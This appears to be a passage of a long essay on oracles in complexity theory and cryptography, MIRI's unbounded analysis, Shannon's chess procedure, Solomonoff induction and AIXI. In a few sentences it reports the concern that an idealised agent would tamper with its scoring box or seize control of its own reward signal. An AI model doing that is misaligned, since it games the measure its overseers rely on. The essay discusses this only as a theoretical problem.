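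Strictly, there was already a counterexample. In 1977 Hopcroft himself, with Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant, had proved that a machine limited to a given amount of memory can solve more problems than one limited to the same number of steps. Hartmanis and colleagues construct an oracle that makes the two equally powerful, so the theorem does not relativise. They find it surprising that nobody had cited it against the general belief, particularly as its proof uses little more than simulation and diagonalisation. However, the simulation saves memory by recomputing parts of the simulated machine's work, and it leaves no room to write out the long queries that the original machine could make. The example also shows that an oracle can remove a difference that really exists, as well as create one.

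### The random oracle hypothesis

Baker, Gill and Solovay designed their oracles to produce particular answers. In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed choosing the oracle at random instead, tossing a fair coin for each string to decide whether it belongs to the oracle's set. They proved that P and NP differ for almost every oracle, that is, with probability 1 over the random choice. Most of their other results also agreed with what researchers already believed about machines without oracles. A random oracle has no structure to favour one kind of machine, so they proposed that whatever holds for almost every oracle also holds without one, which became known as the random oracle hypothesis.

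Interactive proofs supplied the most convincing refutation. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that the answer to some question is yes. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins that the prover does not see. If the answer is yes, the verifier must accept with probability above two thirds, and if the answer is no, it must accept with probability below one third, no matter how the prover cheats. IP is the class of problems with such proofs.

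*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) illustrates the idea with two networks of points and lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points turns one network into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always tell if the claim is true, but can only guess if it is false, because the shuffled network could then have come from either. With 20 points the verifier repeats this 20 times, and a cheating prover has one chance in 1,048,576 of getting every answer right.

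Few people expected interactive proofs to be very powerful. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle for which some problems in co-NP, the class in which every "no" has a short proof, have no interactive proofs. They conjectured that the same was true without the oracle. In 1989 Fortnow and three colleagues disproved this by showing that every problem in co-NP has an interactive proof. Adi Shamir then extended the result to all of PSPACE, which gave IP = PSPACE.

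Chang and colleagues proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every oracle. Their test problem is to decide whether the oracle's set contains an odd number of strings of length n. A machine with polynomial memory can query every such string in turn, storing only whether the count so far is odd or even. A verifier cannot query most of them, and it cannot rely on the prover for the rest, because adding or removing a single string reverses the right answer. If the verifier is unlikely to query that string, it will probably not detect the change, so it cannot be reliable for both versions of the set.

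At length 20, a verifier that runs for fewer than 8,000 steps fails for at least 47 per cent of random oracles. The general proof needs a failure rate of only one third. If the lengths are spaced far enough apart, the probability that a verifier is right on all of the first k is then at most (2/3)ᵏ, which is about 0.0003 for k = 20 and approaches zero as k grows. Any given verifier therefore has zero probability of being right at every length. Because verifiers are programs, there are only countably many of them, so the probability that any of them is right at every length is also zero. IP therefore differs from PSPACE relative to almost every oracle, even though the two are equal without one.

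A small change in the definition of IP reverses the result. Chang and colleagues define a class IPP with the same kind of verifier, but it need only accept with a probability above one half when the answer is yes and below one half when it is no. IPP equals PSPACE with every oracle and without one. IP and IPP therefore contain the same problems when there is no oracle, but a random oracle separates them. Hartmanis and colleagues conclude that adding an oracle changes the machines rather than the class of problems they solve, so two descriptions of the same class can give different classes once an oracle is added.

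### Why the proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativise

The proof depends on the details of ordinary computation. One step of a Turing machine depends only on its state and the symbol under its head, so a fairly short formula can describe an entire computation. The prover and verifier turn this formula into arithmetic, replacing "x and y" with x × y and "not x" with 1 − x. The result is a polynomial, which can also be evaluated at numbers that aren't truth values, such as 5. If the prover makes a false claim about the polynomial, the verifier can probably expose it by checking the polynomial at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 20 in one variable agree at no more than 20 points, so a point chosen at random from a million will almost always reveal a difference.

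An oracle blocks this method because a step that consults it depends on the whole query, and there may be no short formula for the answers. The oracle's answers are also defined only for strings of 0s and 1s, so the verifier has nothing to check at values such as 5 or 500.

Researchers have disagreed about which of these obstacles matters. Hartmanis and colleagues stress the first, that each step of an ordinary computation uses only local information. Fortnow argues against a related explanation, that the results hold because a proof can be checked a small piece at a time. He shows that this property relativises if the checker has reasonable access to the oracle. He also shows that IP = PSPACE remains true for oracles that supply the extra arithmetic values, which suggests that an ordinary oracle lacks the algebra the proof needs. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson developed this idea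 into a further barrier, called algebrisation, and showed that proofs which still work with these richer oracles cannot settle P versus NP either.

### Random oracles in cryptography

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short string that looks random. Many security systems rely on one, but it is hard to state exactly which properties of the function they need. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, proposed the random oracle model to get around this difficulty. The designer assumes that everyone, including the attacker, can query the same random oracle, which gives each new question a random answer and repeats that answer if anyone asks again. The designer proves the system secure under this assumption, then replaces the oracle with a hash function.

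To sign a message digitally, a signer hashes it and then applies an operation that is easy to check but that only the holder of a secret key can carry out. The usual requirements for a hash function, such as that nobody can find two messages with the same hash, are not enough to prove this method secure. Bellare and Rogaway proved it secure by treating the hash function as a random oracle. They called the final step, replacing the oracle with a real hash function, heuristic, and pointed out that a hash function cannot behave like a random function because it has a short description. They also warned that it is easy to invent unnatural systems that are secure with the oracle but fail with a particular hash function, so the design must be "independent" of the hash function, a condition they did not define.

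In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) give an example that works for any hash function f. A device receives a message m, queries the oracle about m, and reveals its secret if the answer is f(m). If the oracle gives random 256-bit answers, each message has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of a match, so the secret is safe. If f replaces the oracle, every message matches and the device reveals its secret.

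Canetti and colleagues show that this can happen even if the designer chooses the hash function at random from a large family after the system is complete. In outline, they alter a secure signature system so that the signer treats each message as the text of a program, runs the program on its own text and compares the output with the oracle's answer about that text. If they match, the signer reveals the secret key. With a random oracle, nobody can write a program that produces a match except by extraordinary luck. When a real hash function replaces the oracle, it is a program whose text is public, so an attacker can submit that text as the message and receive the key. The full construction adds a way to keep the signer's work within a fixed polynomial limit.

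The altered system is insecure with every hash function. A proof in the random oracle model still shows that a successful attack must do something with the hash function besides querying it. But the example shows that such an attack need not exploit a flaw in the particular function, although many cryptographers had thought it must. Canetti and colleagues can alter practically any system this way, but they do not claim that any system in use has the same weakness.

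Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi could not agree on what to conclude about the random oracle model, so they published separate conclusions. Canetti called the model a bad abstraction. He observed that breaking every version of a system whose proof used the model would not necessarily solve the hard mathematical problem on which the proof relied. Goldreich accepted the model as a sanity check that can expose some bad designs, but advised against publishing such proofs while people misunderstood them. Halevi regarded it as a useful engineering tool and preferred standards with a proof in the model to standards with no proof.

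Halevi's view is closest to what cryptographers do. Systems designed with the model tend to be simple and fast, and a proof rules out every attack that only queries the hash function, which is often the easiest kind to find. Some protocols designed to avoid the model have had weaknesses that the originals lacked. But the counterexamples have become less artificial. The Fiat–Shamir transformation turns an interactive proof into one that a reader can check alone, by replacing the verifier's random questions with a hash of the earlier messages. In 2025 researchers published new attacks on it. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, describes the situations they apply to as slightly less weird than before but still highly contrived, and practical attacks as unlikely.

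### Counting queries

Some results proved with an oracle remain useful unchanged because they concern how much information a solver needs. In these results, called query bounds, we count only the questions put to the oracle and allow the solver unlimited computing power between them. If the solver still needs a million questions, neither faster hardware nor a halting oracle can reduce that number.

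A well-known example is Dana Angluin's 1987 method for identifying a hidden finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states that accepts some strings and rejects others. The learner may ask a teacher whether the automaton accepts a particular string. It may also propose a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a string on which the two automata differ. The method identifies an automaton with n states after at most n − 1 wrong proposals, and the total number of questions is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

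Both kinds of question matter. Suppose the hidden automaton accepts exactly one string, a binary string of length 20. It needs only 22 states. A learner that can ask only about individual strings may have to try 1,048,575 of them before it knows which one is accepted. A learner that can also propose an automaton can start with one that accepts nothing, and the only counterexample the teacher can give is the accepted string. The difference comes entirely from the information in the teacher's answers, since neither learner has much to compute.

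Such a bound applies to a real learner only if the learner gets its information in the way the model describes. A program that can open the lock and inspect its mechanism may not need to guess. Cryptographers use query counts similarly. Bellare and Rogaway suggest stating an attacker's chance of success in terms of the number of queries it makes, which gives exact figures for attacks that treat the hash function as a black box.

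### Oracles that add no power

We can safely remove an oracle if the machines could have worked out its answers within their own limits. An oracle is low for a class of problems if giving it to the machines that define the class does not enlarge the class. Any problem in P is low for P. Suppose a program takes n³ steps on an input of length n. It can make at most n³ queries, each at most n³ symbols long. If a subroutine can answer a query in the square of the query's length, each answer takes at most n⁶ steps, and replacing every query with a call to the subroutine adds at most n³ × n⁶ = n⁹ steps. That is 512 billion steps for n = 20, but n⁹ is still polynomial.

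Whether an oracle is low, meaning that adding it lets machines solve nothing new, depends on the limits placed on those machines. The oracles of Baker, Gill and Solovay are computable, so they add nothing to what machines can compute given enough time. But B is not low for polynomial time, because no polynomial-time program can compute its answers. An oracle for an NP problem may also enlarge NP. A machine with the oracle can use a "no" answer directly, whereas NP guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. If every problem in NP were low for NP, then NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

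### A test for claims about intelligence

These results suggest that we should check whether the proof behind any claim about what an intelligent system can or cannot do uses anything that an oracle would change. We can do this by giving every machine in the proof the same oracle and checking each step again.

Running any predictor and reversing each of its guesses produces a sequence on which every guess is wrong. This argument also works when the predictor has an oracle, so it cannot reveal a weakness that only ordinary programs have.

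Suppose only one of a million actions brings a reward. The claim that an agent must try nearly all of them to find it is a query bound. A halting oracle would not change this bound, but a description of the environment might, because the agent could then work out the right action without trying the others. Anyone applying the claim to a real agent has to show that trial and error is the agent's only source of information.

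A proof about programs that decide to cooperate after reading each other's source code may fail if the programs can consult an oracle. An ordinary program's code and input determine what it does, but the behaviour of a program with an oracle also depends on answers that are not in the code. For the same reason, a proof about programs with an oracle may not carry over to ordinary programs. Designers of debate protocols that treat human judgement as an oracle have the same difficulty. Nobody can write out human judgement as a formula, so they need proofs that relativise, meaning proofs that hold whatever oracle is added.

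## Solving a problem with unlimited computing power first

Some AI researchers assume unlimited computing power, although nobody could run the programs they describe. They want to know whether they could solve a problem at all before they consider how much computing power a solution would need. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded and which later came to focus on the safety of advanced AI, call this method unbounded analysis. An unbounded solution is a fully specified procedure that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power, and a bounded solution is one that a real computer can run.

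In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky separates the assumption of unlimited computing power from other simplifications that often accompany it. A theorist may also assume that an agent knows its environment perfectly, or that the environment stays the same while the agent thinks. Those assumptions can mislead even when the agent's computing power is modest.

### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In the 1830s American audiences paid to watch the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. Poe argued in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (April 1836) that a person was hiding inside. He was right about that, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess.

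Poe compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that wheels and gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess does, and the opponent may do anything. He concluded that only a mind could play, and he thought this could be proved mathematically.

Yudkowsky credits Poe with noticing that chess is hard for a computer because a game can continue in a huge number of ways. But a machine can play without knowing what its opponent will do, as long as it has a rule that gives it a move in every position. The American mathematician Claude Shannon mentions a very simple rule, which is to number the legal moves in some standard order and play the first. A machine that followed it would play terribly, but each of its moves would follow from the position as necessarily as the steps of a sum. Shannon (1950),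 in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, found a second mistake in Poe's essay. Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that sometimes wins, so he took the Turk's occasional defeats as evidence of a human player.

Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly:

1. From the current position, the computer lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. The list is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.
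2. It marks each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won.
3. It works backwards. A position with White to move gets the highest value that White can reach from it, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest value that Black can reach.
4. It plays a move that leads to the best value for its own side.

A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 variations, and 40 moves by each side give roughly 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a computer checking a million variations per second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

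To get a program that could run, Shannon kept the same procedure but stopped it after a few moves and estimated the value of the position instead of using the final result. The estimate counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. In one of his examples, White has three possible moves, worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the first.

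Later programmers found that much of this search is unnecessary. Once the program has calculated that the first move guarantees +1, it can drop the second move as soon as it finds the reply that scores −7, without checking Black's other replies. Yudkowsky names this technique, alpha-beta pruning, as one of several basic insights that came in the 47 years between the unbounded solution in Shannon's paper and a practical one, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

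Alonzo Church and Turing worked out what computation is between Poe's time and Shannon's, and Yudkowsky thinks this is the main reason Shannon had an easier time. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Leonardo Torres y Quevedo and Babbage were both at work before there was a general theory of computation. In 1914 Torres y Quevedo, a Spanish engineer, built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, using explicit rules and no exhaustive search. Samuel Pizelo argues in *Game Studies* that Babbage's study of games, including chess, helped him design his engines.

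### Problems that more computing power would not solve

The central claim of unbounded analysis is that if you cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power, you do not yet understand what solving it involves. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used this claim to choose research problems. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), he imagines a computer the size of Jupiter with access to factories and laboratories, and asks how to program it to make as much diamond as possible, a problem nobody knows how to solve.

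He contrasts this with a computer vision task. An indestructible box displays a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. The giant computer could treat every program up to some length as a possible description of the box and discard those inconsistent with what it has seen. It could then choose the answers that the remaining programs predict will score well, giving more weight to shorter programs. It would never need to represent what is in the picture, because the box supplies the score. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the computer's best plan would probably be to open it and alter the score.

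A program meant to make diamond is not given a score for how much diamond there is. It would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the bonds between them, and keep doing so after it had learned enough physics to replace the atoms in that model with protons, neutrons and electrons. Unlimited computing power removes the difficulty of searching through possibilities, but the programmer still has to specify what the search is for.

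Part of the central claim is simple logic, because a program that works on a real computer would also work on a larger one. But this does not mean that researchers have to find the unbounded solution first, or that people with a working program understand it.

Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a search modelled on natural selection to design an oscillating circuit. One result lacked the capacitors a human designer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares takes this as a warning against relying on a powerful search process that nobody understands. The experiment is also evidence that a search can find a working solution before anyone understands the problem. Soares wrote in 2015 that researchers could solve language processing in principle but were nowhere near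 solving it in practice. Developers have since made great progress on it by training large neural networks whose inner workings they still largely cannot explain. The central claim is therefore a better guide for people who need to know why a system works than for people predicting how someone will build one.

Another advantage of unbounded solutions is that their consequences are hard to evade. Yudkowsky considers AIXI a landmark because Hutter specified it completely. When critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that Hutter had meant something else. An exact ideal also lets people prove results without running it. Shannon proves that White can always get at least a draw in a version of chess where a player may pass. If White has a winning first move, White can play it. If not, White can pass, and Black then faces the mirror image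 of the same position and has no winning move either.

### Problems that exist only for limited reasoners

Shannon jokes about a game between two players of unlimited intellect. They look at the board, and then one resigns or they agree to a draw. To such players, being a pawn ahead in a won position is as good as having mate in one, so a theory of perfect chess doesn't include how difficult a won position is to win. Human players find it much easier to win when they are a queen ahead than a pawn ahead, which is why Shannon's estimates have a wide range of values while the exact calculation has only three (win, draw and loss).

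Uncertainty about mathematics is another example. Someone who has not worked out a distant digit of π can sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of one tenth, but a reasoner with unlimited computing power would calculate the digit. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, explains that a probability distribution that respects all logical relations between statements must give probability 0 or 1 to any statement the axioms prove or disprove. A theory of mathematical uncertainty has to relax this requirement. MIRI's researchers therefore studied reasoners that had not yet deduced everything, but allowed them far more computing power than any real machine has. When a reviewer objected that such algorithms take exponential time, Soares replied that the existing ideals were uncomputable, so an algorithm that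 was merely very slow counted as progress.

Another reviewer objected that the results guaranteed good behaviour only in the long run. A system could satisfy the guarantee and still be certain today of something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct that certainty. Soares answered that he was using simple models to fill the most basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. That is a reason to do the research, but it does not answer the objection for anyone who must rely on a system with a fixed amount of computing power.

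In the comments on Soares's 2015 essay, one reader suggested that unlimited computing power might make some problems harder. His example was simulating an infinite universe. A programmer with unlimited power may try to compute all of it, whereas a good practical method computes only the parts that someone looks at, so the amount of computing it needs does not depend on the universe's size. Soares replied that a programmer can always leave computing power unused.

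A second reader answered that the assumption can still misdirect researchers' attention. In the diamond problem, it leads us to imagine a single true model of the world, made of fundamental particles, and then to ask where the carbon atoms have gone. A system with limited resources would keep several models and use the most detailed one only when the extra precision was worth the time. The problem would then be to keep the models consistent with one another, which the reader expected AI developers to have to solve anyway. Soares is right that extra power cannot take a solution away, but the second reader argues that the assumption affects which solutions researchers look for.

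### Halting oracles and very large finite computers

"Unlimited computing power" can mean a halting oracle or an ordinary computer of enormous but finite size. A finite computer is enough for perfect chess. In *Unphysically large finite computer* (2016), Yudkowsky guesses that a clever civilisation might get 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of our universe, which is far too few for a computation with 9^9^9^9 steps. He regards a computer that could run one that long as equivalent to a halting oracle for practical purposes, since we will never have either.

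A finite computer and a halting oracle are very different mathematically. The computer can check Goldbach's conjecture only up to some number, while the oracle can settle it with one query. The finite computer has an advantage where programs reason about themselves or each other. Suppose a program H decides whether any given program stops within N steps, for some huge N, by running that program for N steps. We can try to make H fail, as in the proof of the halting theorem, by writing a program Q that runs H on Q's own text and then does the opposite of what H predicts.

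1. Q starts by running H, which takes more than N steps.
2. Q has therefore not stopped after N steps, so H's answer is no.
3. Q then does the opposite and stops.
4. H was right, because Q stopped only after more than N steps.

With the time limit there is no contradiction, and all we learn is that Q takes longer than N steps.

A commenter on Soares's essay argued that an agent with a large enough budget can simulate one known to use at most a million steps. But if two agents may each use any finite number of steps, neither can set a limit in advance on how many the other might use, and the paradoxes of self-reference return. The commenter recommended starting with strict limits and letting them grow only at the end of the argument.

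Yudkowsky agrees that replacing an infinite computation with a vast finite one can bring new insights. One of his examples is Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that reason about their own proofs. Critch's version accounts for proof length. Soares credits this work with showing that realistic programs that are not copies of each other can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable. A finite assumption can still mislead, since the oracles that gave opposite answers about P and NP were both computable.

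### How an unbounded solution can fail

Nobody can run an unbounded solution, so mistakes that a test would catch may survive. Yudkowsky describes several that he regards as typical.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a philosopher claims that an ideal chess program would choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and gives this quantity a symbol without saying what determines it. A programmer trying to build it writes the code that displays the board and accepts the opponent's moves. She uses random numbers as a placeholder for goodness, but later finds that she cannot write the code to calculate it. Yudkowsky calls this missing part an "Oracle of Move Goodness". He suggests that theorists ask themselves whether they could write the code yet, which they can do at a whiteboard without building the rest of the program.

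The trouble with the oracle of move goodness is that it has no definition, not that it is uncomputable. A halting oracle is also uncomputable, but its definition fixes the right answer to every question. Shannon supplied a definition for chess, with values of +1, 0 and −1 for won, drawn and lost positions, although calculating them is impractical. In the game of Nim, where players take matches from piles, the same question has a quick answer. We write the number of matches in each pile in binary, one above another, and the player about to move is losing if every column contains an even number of 1s. With piles of 3, 5 and 6, the rows are 011, 101 and 110. Each column contains two 1s, so the player to move is losing.

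Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove the problem under study. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study how an agent could have good reason to build a successor much like itself, with the same goals. Unlimited computing power seems to let the agent check a successor by simulating it exactly. This requires the agent to be larger than the successor, so every successor would have to be weaker than the agent that built it. It also removes the interesting question of how an agent can trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot foresee. Yudkowsky advises turning whatever the easy solution left out into a new requirement. Here, the agent must approve its successor on general grounds, without knowing exactly what it will do.

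With that requirement, unlimited computing power no longer makes the problem easy. Suppose the agent acts only on what it can prove, and its successor uses the same system of proof. To approve the successor, the agent would have to prove that whatever the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. The agent can trust a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation's system is weaker than the last. This difficulty may come from using formal logic. Soares agreed with a reviewer that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid it, and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI's researchers wanted to find out exactly how such reasoning would work.

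The third mistake is to hide the difficulty in a formula. Theorists can specify an ideal agent that is completely separate from its environment, but not one that might drop an anvil on its own hardware. Adding a term for the value of all the effects an action has on the agent itself would not solve this problem unless the theorist also explained how to calculate that term. Yudkowsky's warning sign for this mistake and the previous one is that the paper was very easy to write.

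### The lookup table

A different objection is that unlimited computing power removes what makes a system intelligent. Shannon noted that a computer could play perfect chess by looking up the right move for every position in a "dictionary" of about 10⁴³ entries. Such a computer would not have to think about its moves.

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine to argue that behaviour alone cannot make something intelligent. His machine stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever the other person types something, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and replies with the next line. Up to that length it would talk as well as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. The machine did not need to be practical, because Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample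 can refute a definition.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson replied that the size of the table matters. With 30 possible symbols, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, the table would need over 10⁹⁷ entries, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. We can therefore ask whether a program can hold conversations while its size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the conversation. A lookup table cannot, and any program that can must exploit some structure in language and the world. Aaronson's reply explains why we can learn so little from the table about any machine we might actually meet, but it does not rescue the definition that Block attacked, because it adds a requirement about how the behaviour is produced.

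Both arguments count against treating an unbounded solution as a theory of intelligence, but they are weaker objections to using one to clarify a problem. Shannon's search program is short and specifies how to find each move, while the table includes no method for finding its entries. Wyeth gives an extreme case in *Paradigms for computation* (2025). For any fixed size, a finite table could list which programs up to that size stop, so some finite circuit solves the halting problem for all of them. But no general method can produce these tables for every size.

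### Ideal programs and learning

Wyeth's essay argues that computability theory misled people about AI even though its theorems are correct. In the twentieth century, some people inferred from Gödel's theorem that computers could never do mathematics as people do. Wyeth thinks AI's progress in mathematics has made that inference look mistaken, and he asks what the theory left out.

He first suggests that logicians imagined a program as a fixed set of instructions working on small, tidy inputs, whereas modern AI systems take in vast amounts of untidy data. He does not think this is quite right, because Turing's universal machine already accepts a whole program as its input. He prefers the explanation that logicians did not study learning, and in particular algorithms that sometimes fail. A classical algorithm solves its problem correctly every time, while a learning algorithm usually works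 but can fail when its data are unrepresentative.

Wyeth's criticism fits the people who drew conclusions about AI from computability theory better than the study of ideal programs as a whole. He makes an exception for E. Mark Gold, who studied language learning in the 1960s, and Solomonoff induction is an ideal program designed to learn. Complexity theorists in the 1980s also worked extensively with algorithms that may fail, including the verifiers in interactive proofs.

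Wyeth's point about recent AI is harder to answer. Shane Legg proved that no simple algorithm can predict every sequence that a computable source might produce. Large language models do not contradict this result, because training turns a fairly simple procedure into a very complicated predictor before anyone uses it. Wyeth compares them to a short program that reads a learning algorithm from the beginning of its input and runs it. That algorithm can be as complicated as the data allow. He concludes that a theory of the short program may not explain much about the algorithm it runs, and he doubts that anyone will ever understand individual trained networks well.

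One commenter was more hopeful about understanding them, and blamed the weakness of existing learning theory on its usual assumption of the worst possible data. Another argued that the missing ingredient was limited resources, not learning. A machine that only has to exist mathematically can trivially solve any problem, so in his view the limits are what make human abilities hard to explain. Wyeth thought this was only partly true.

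A third commenter pointed out that computability theory's oracle machine already models a computer that receives information from outside, with the world as its oracle. The commenter acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. Turing's oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but a real computer changes the world by acting on it, so it may get a different answer the next time.

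## Solomonoff induction and AIXI as uncomputable ideals

With unlimited computing power, chess would be easy because the rules determine every possible game. Predicting the stock market or babysitting a nephew, two examples from Leike and Hutter, would still seem hard because nobody can write down the rules. Solomonoff induction and AIXI are proposed solutions that replace the missing rules with a weighted mixture of all the rules a program could follow. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published his ideal method of prediction in 1964, and Hutter extended it in 2000 to an agent that acts.

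### Solomonoff's prior

We first choose a universal machine U, which reads a program as a string of 0s and 1s and runs it, printing digits that it cannot take back. A program may print for ever, or it may print a few digits and then fall silent. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each bit of the program. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program p with |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

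M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A 3-bit program that prints x adds 1/8 to the total, and a 10-bit program adds 1/1,024. Any bits U reads after it has printed x do not count as a new program. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). A program drops out of the calculation when it prints a wrong digit, and the others keep their original weights.

To calculate M(x) exactly, we would have to know which programs ever print x. We can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight when it finishes printing x, and the total rises towards M(x). But suppose the total has reached 0.30, and a 3-bit program has printed half of x and then nothing for a billion steps. If it eventually prints the rest, its weight of 1/8 makes M(x) at least 0.425. Finding out whether it will is the halting problem again, so we never know how far the total is below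 M(x).

Predictions are harder to approximate than M(x) itself because they divide one rising total by another, and the ratio can go up or down as the calculation continues. The ratio converges, so the prediction is limit computable, but we cannot tell at any stage whether the current value is too low or too high.

### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff induction learns to predict any source of digits that a program can imitate, including a random source such as a biased coin. Suppose a 1,000-bit program turns fair coin tosses into digits with the same probabilities as the source. Let μ(x) be the true probability that the source's output begins with x.

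1. The first 1,000 random bits that U reads spell out this program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and later bits then serve as its coin tosses. M(x) is therefore at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ × μ(x) for every string x.
2. We charge a predictor log₂(1/q) bits whenever it gave probability q to the digit that came next. This is its log loss. Over a whole string, M loses log₂(1/M(x)) bits in total, which by step 1 is at most 1,000 bits more than a predictor that knows μ would lose.
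3. In natural logarithms, 1,000 bits is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693.
4. By a standard inequality (Pinsker's), the expected extra loss on each digit, in natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared difference between M's probability of a 1 and the true probability.
5. The expected total of these squared differences is therefore at most 693/2, or about 347, even over an infinite sequence.

In general the bound is (ln 2)/2 times the length of the program in bits, so each extra bit adds about 0.35. Because the total is finite, M's predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1. On average, M is wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 digits, and by 0.5 or more on at most about 1,400. The theorem does not determine when these errors occur, and some may come very late.

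If the source is not random and we take M's guess to be the digit to which M assigns the higher probability, each wrong guess means that M gave the true digit a probability of at most one half and lost at least 1 bit. M therefore makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses. A predictor that worked through a list of programs one at a time might make around 2¹⁰⁰⁰. For random sources, Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's result that if a predictor that knows μ makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term that grows like the square root of E.

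The inequality in step 1 also shows why M cannot be computable. If M were computable, some program of n bits could print, at every step, the digit to which M assigns the lower probability. M would then assign the first n + 1 digits a probability of at most 2^(−n−1), but step 1 requires at least 2^(−n).

### AIXI's decision formula

AIXI acts in rounds. In round t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The universal machine now has the agent's actions as a second input, so each program describes an environment that responds to what the agent does. For an agent with a lifetime of m rounds, the formula is

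aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ(p) 2^(−|p|),

where the last sum covers the programs p that print the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. It is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ(p) 2^(−|p|) is Solomonoff's prior with actions added. Any program that got a past percept wrong has dropped out.
- [rₜ + … + rₘ] is the total reward in one possible future.
- Σ(eₘ) adds up these rewards over every possible last percept, each multiplied by its weight.
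- max(aₘ) picks the best last action, given everything that the agent will have seen by then.
- The dots repeat these two operations for each earlier round, back to the present.
- arg max(aₜ) picks the action that now has the highest total.

AIXI follows Shannon's procedure for perfect chess, but takes a weighted average where Shannon assumes the opponent's best reply. The formula leaves out a division by the weight of the history so far, because that weight is the same for every action and doesn't affect which one is chosen.

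Suppose an agent has two rounds left and two doors to choose from, and only two programs, each 3 bits long, fit the past. In one, the left door always gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. If the agent had to fix both choices in advance, any plan would score 2/8. But the maximum for the second round comes after the sum over the first percept, so the agent can use what it learns. If it opens the left door first, it gets 2 in the first environment and, by switching, 1 in the second, for a score of 3/8. The formula therefore includes the value of information without a separate rule for exploring.

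For an infinite lifetime, a discount gives later rewards less weight, so that the total stays finite.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine we choose:

1. Suppose some program computes AIXI's action for every history.
2. We write an environment that runs this program. It pays nothing as long as the agent does what the program computes, and pays 1 in every later round once the agent does anything else.
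3. This environment is itself a program, so AIXI gives it some weight w, perhaps one in a million.
4. AIXI follows its own policy and receives nothing. It learns to predict this, so its expected future reward eventually falls below w.
5. The environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its share of the weight is still at least w. A different action would therefore be worth at least w.
6. AIXI would take that different action, which contradicts the first step.

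### How uncomputable each ideal is

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise ordinary programs could not approach it and it could not guide practical research. They worked out how AIXI and related ideals compare with this standard. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) does the same for several versions of Solomonoff's prior, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) brings the results together. In the table, 0′ is the halting oracle, and 0″ and 0‴ are the next two oracles in the hierarchy.

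| Ideal | Oracle that is enough to compute it | Limit computable? |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's probability for the next digit | 0′ | Yes |
| The same, counting only programs that print for ever | 0″ | No, for some universal machines |
| Best agent for a known, computable environment | 0′ | Yes |
| The same, within a fixed margin of the best | None | Yes, and computable |
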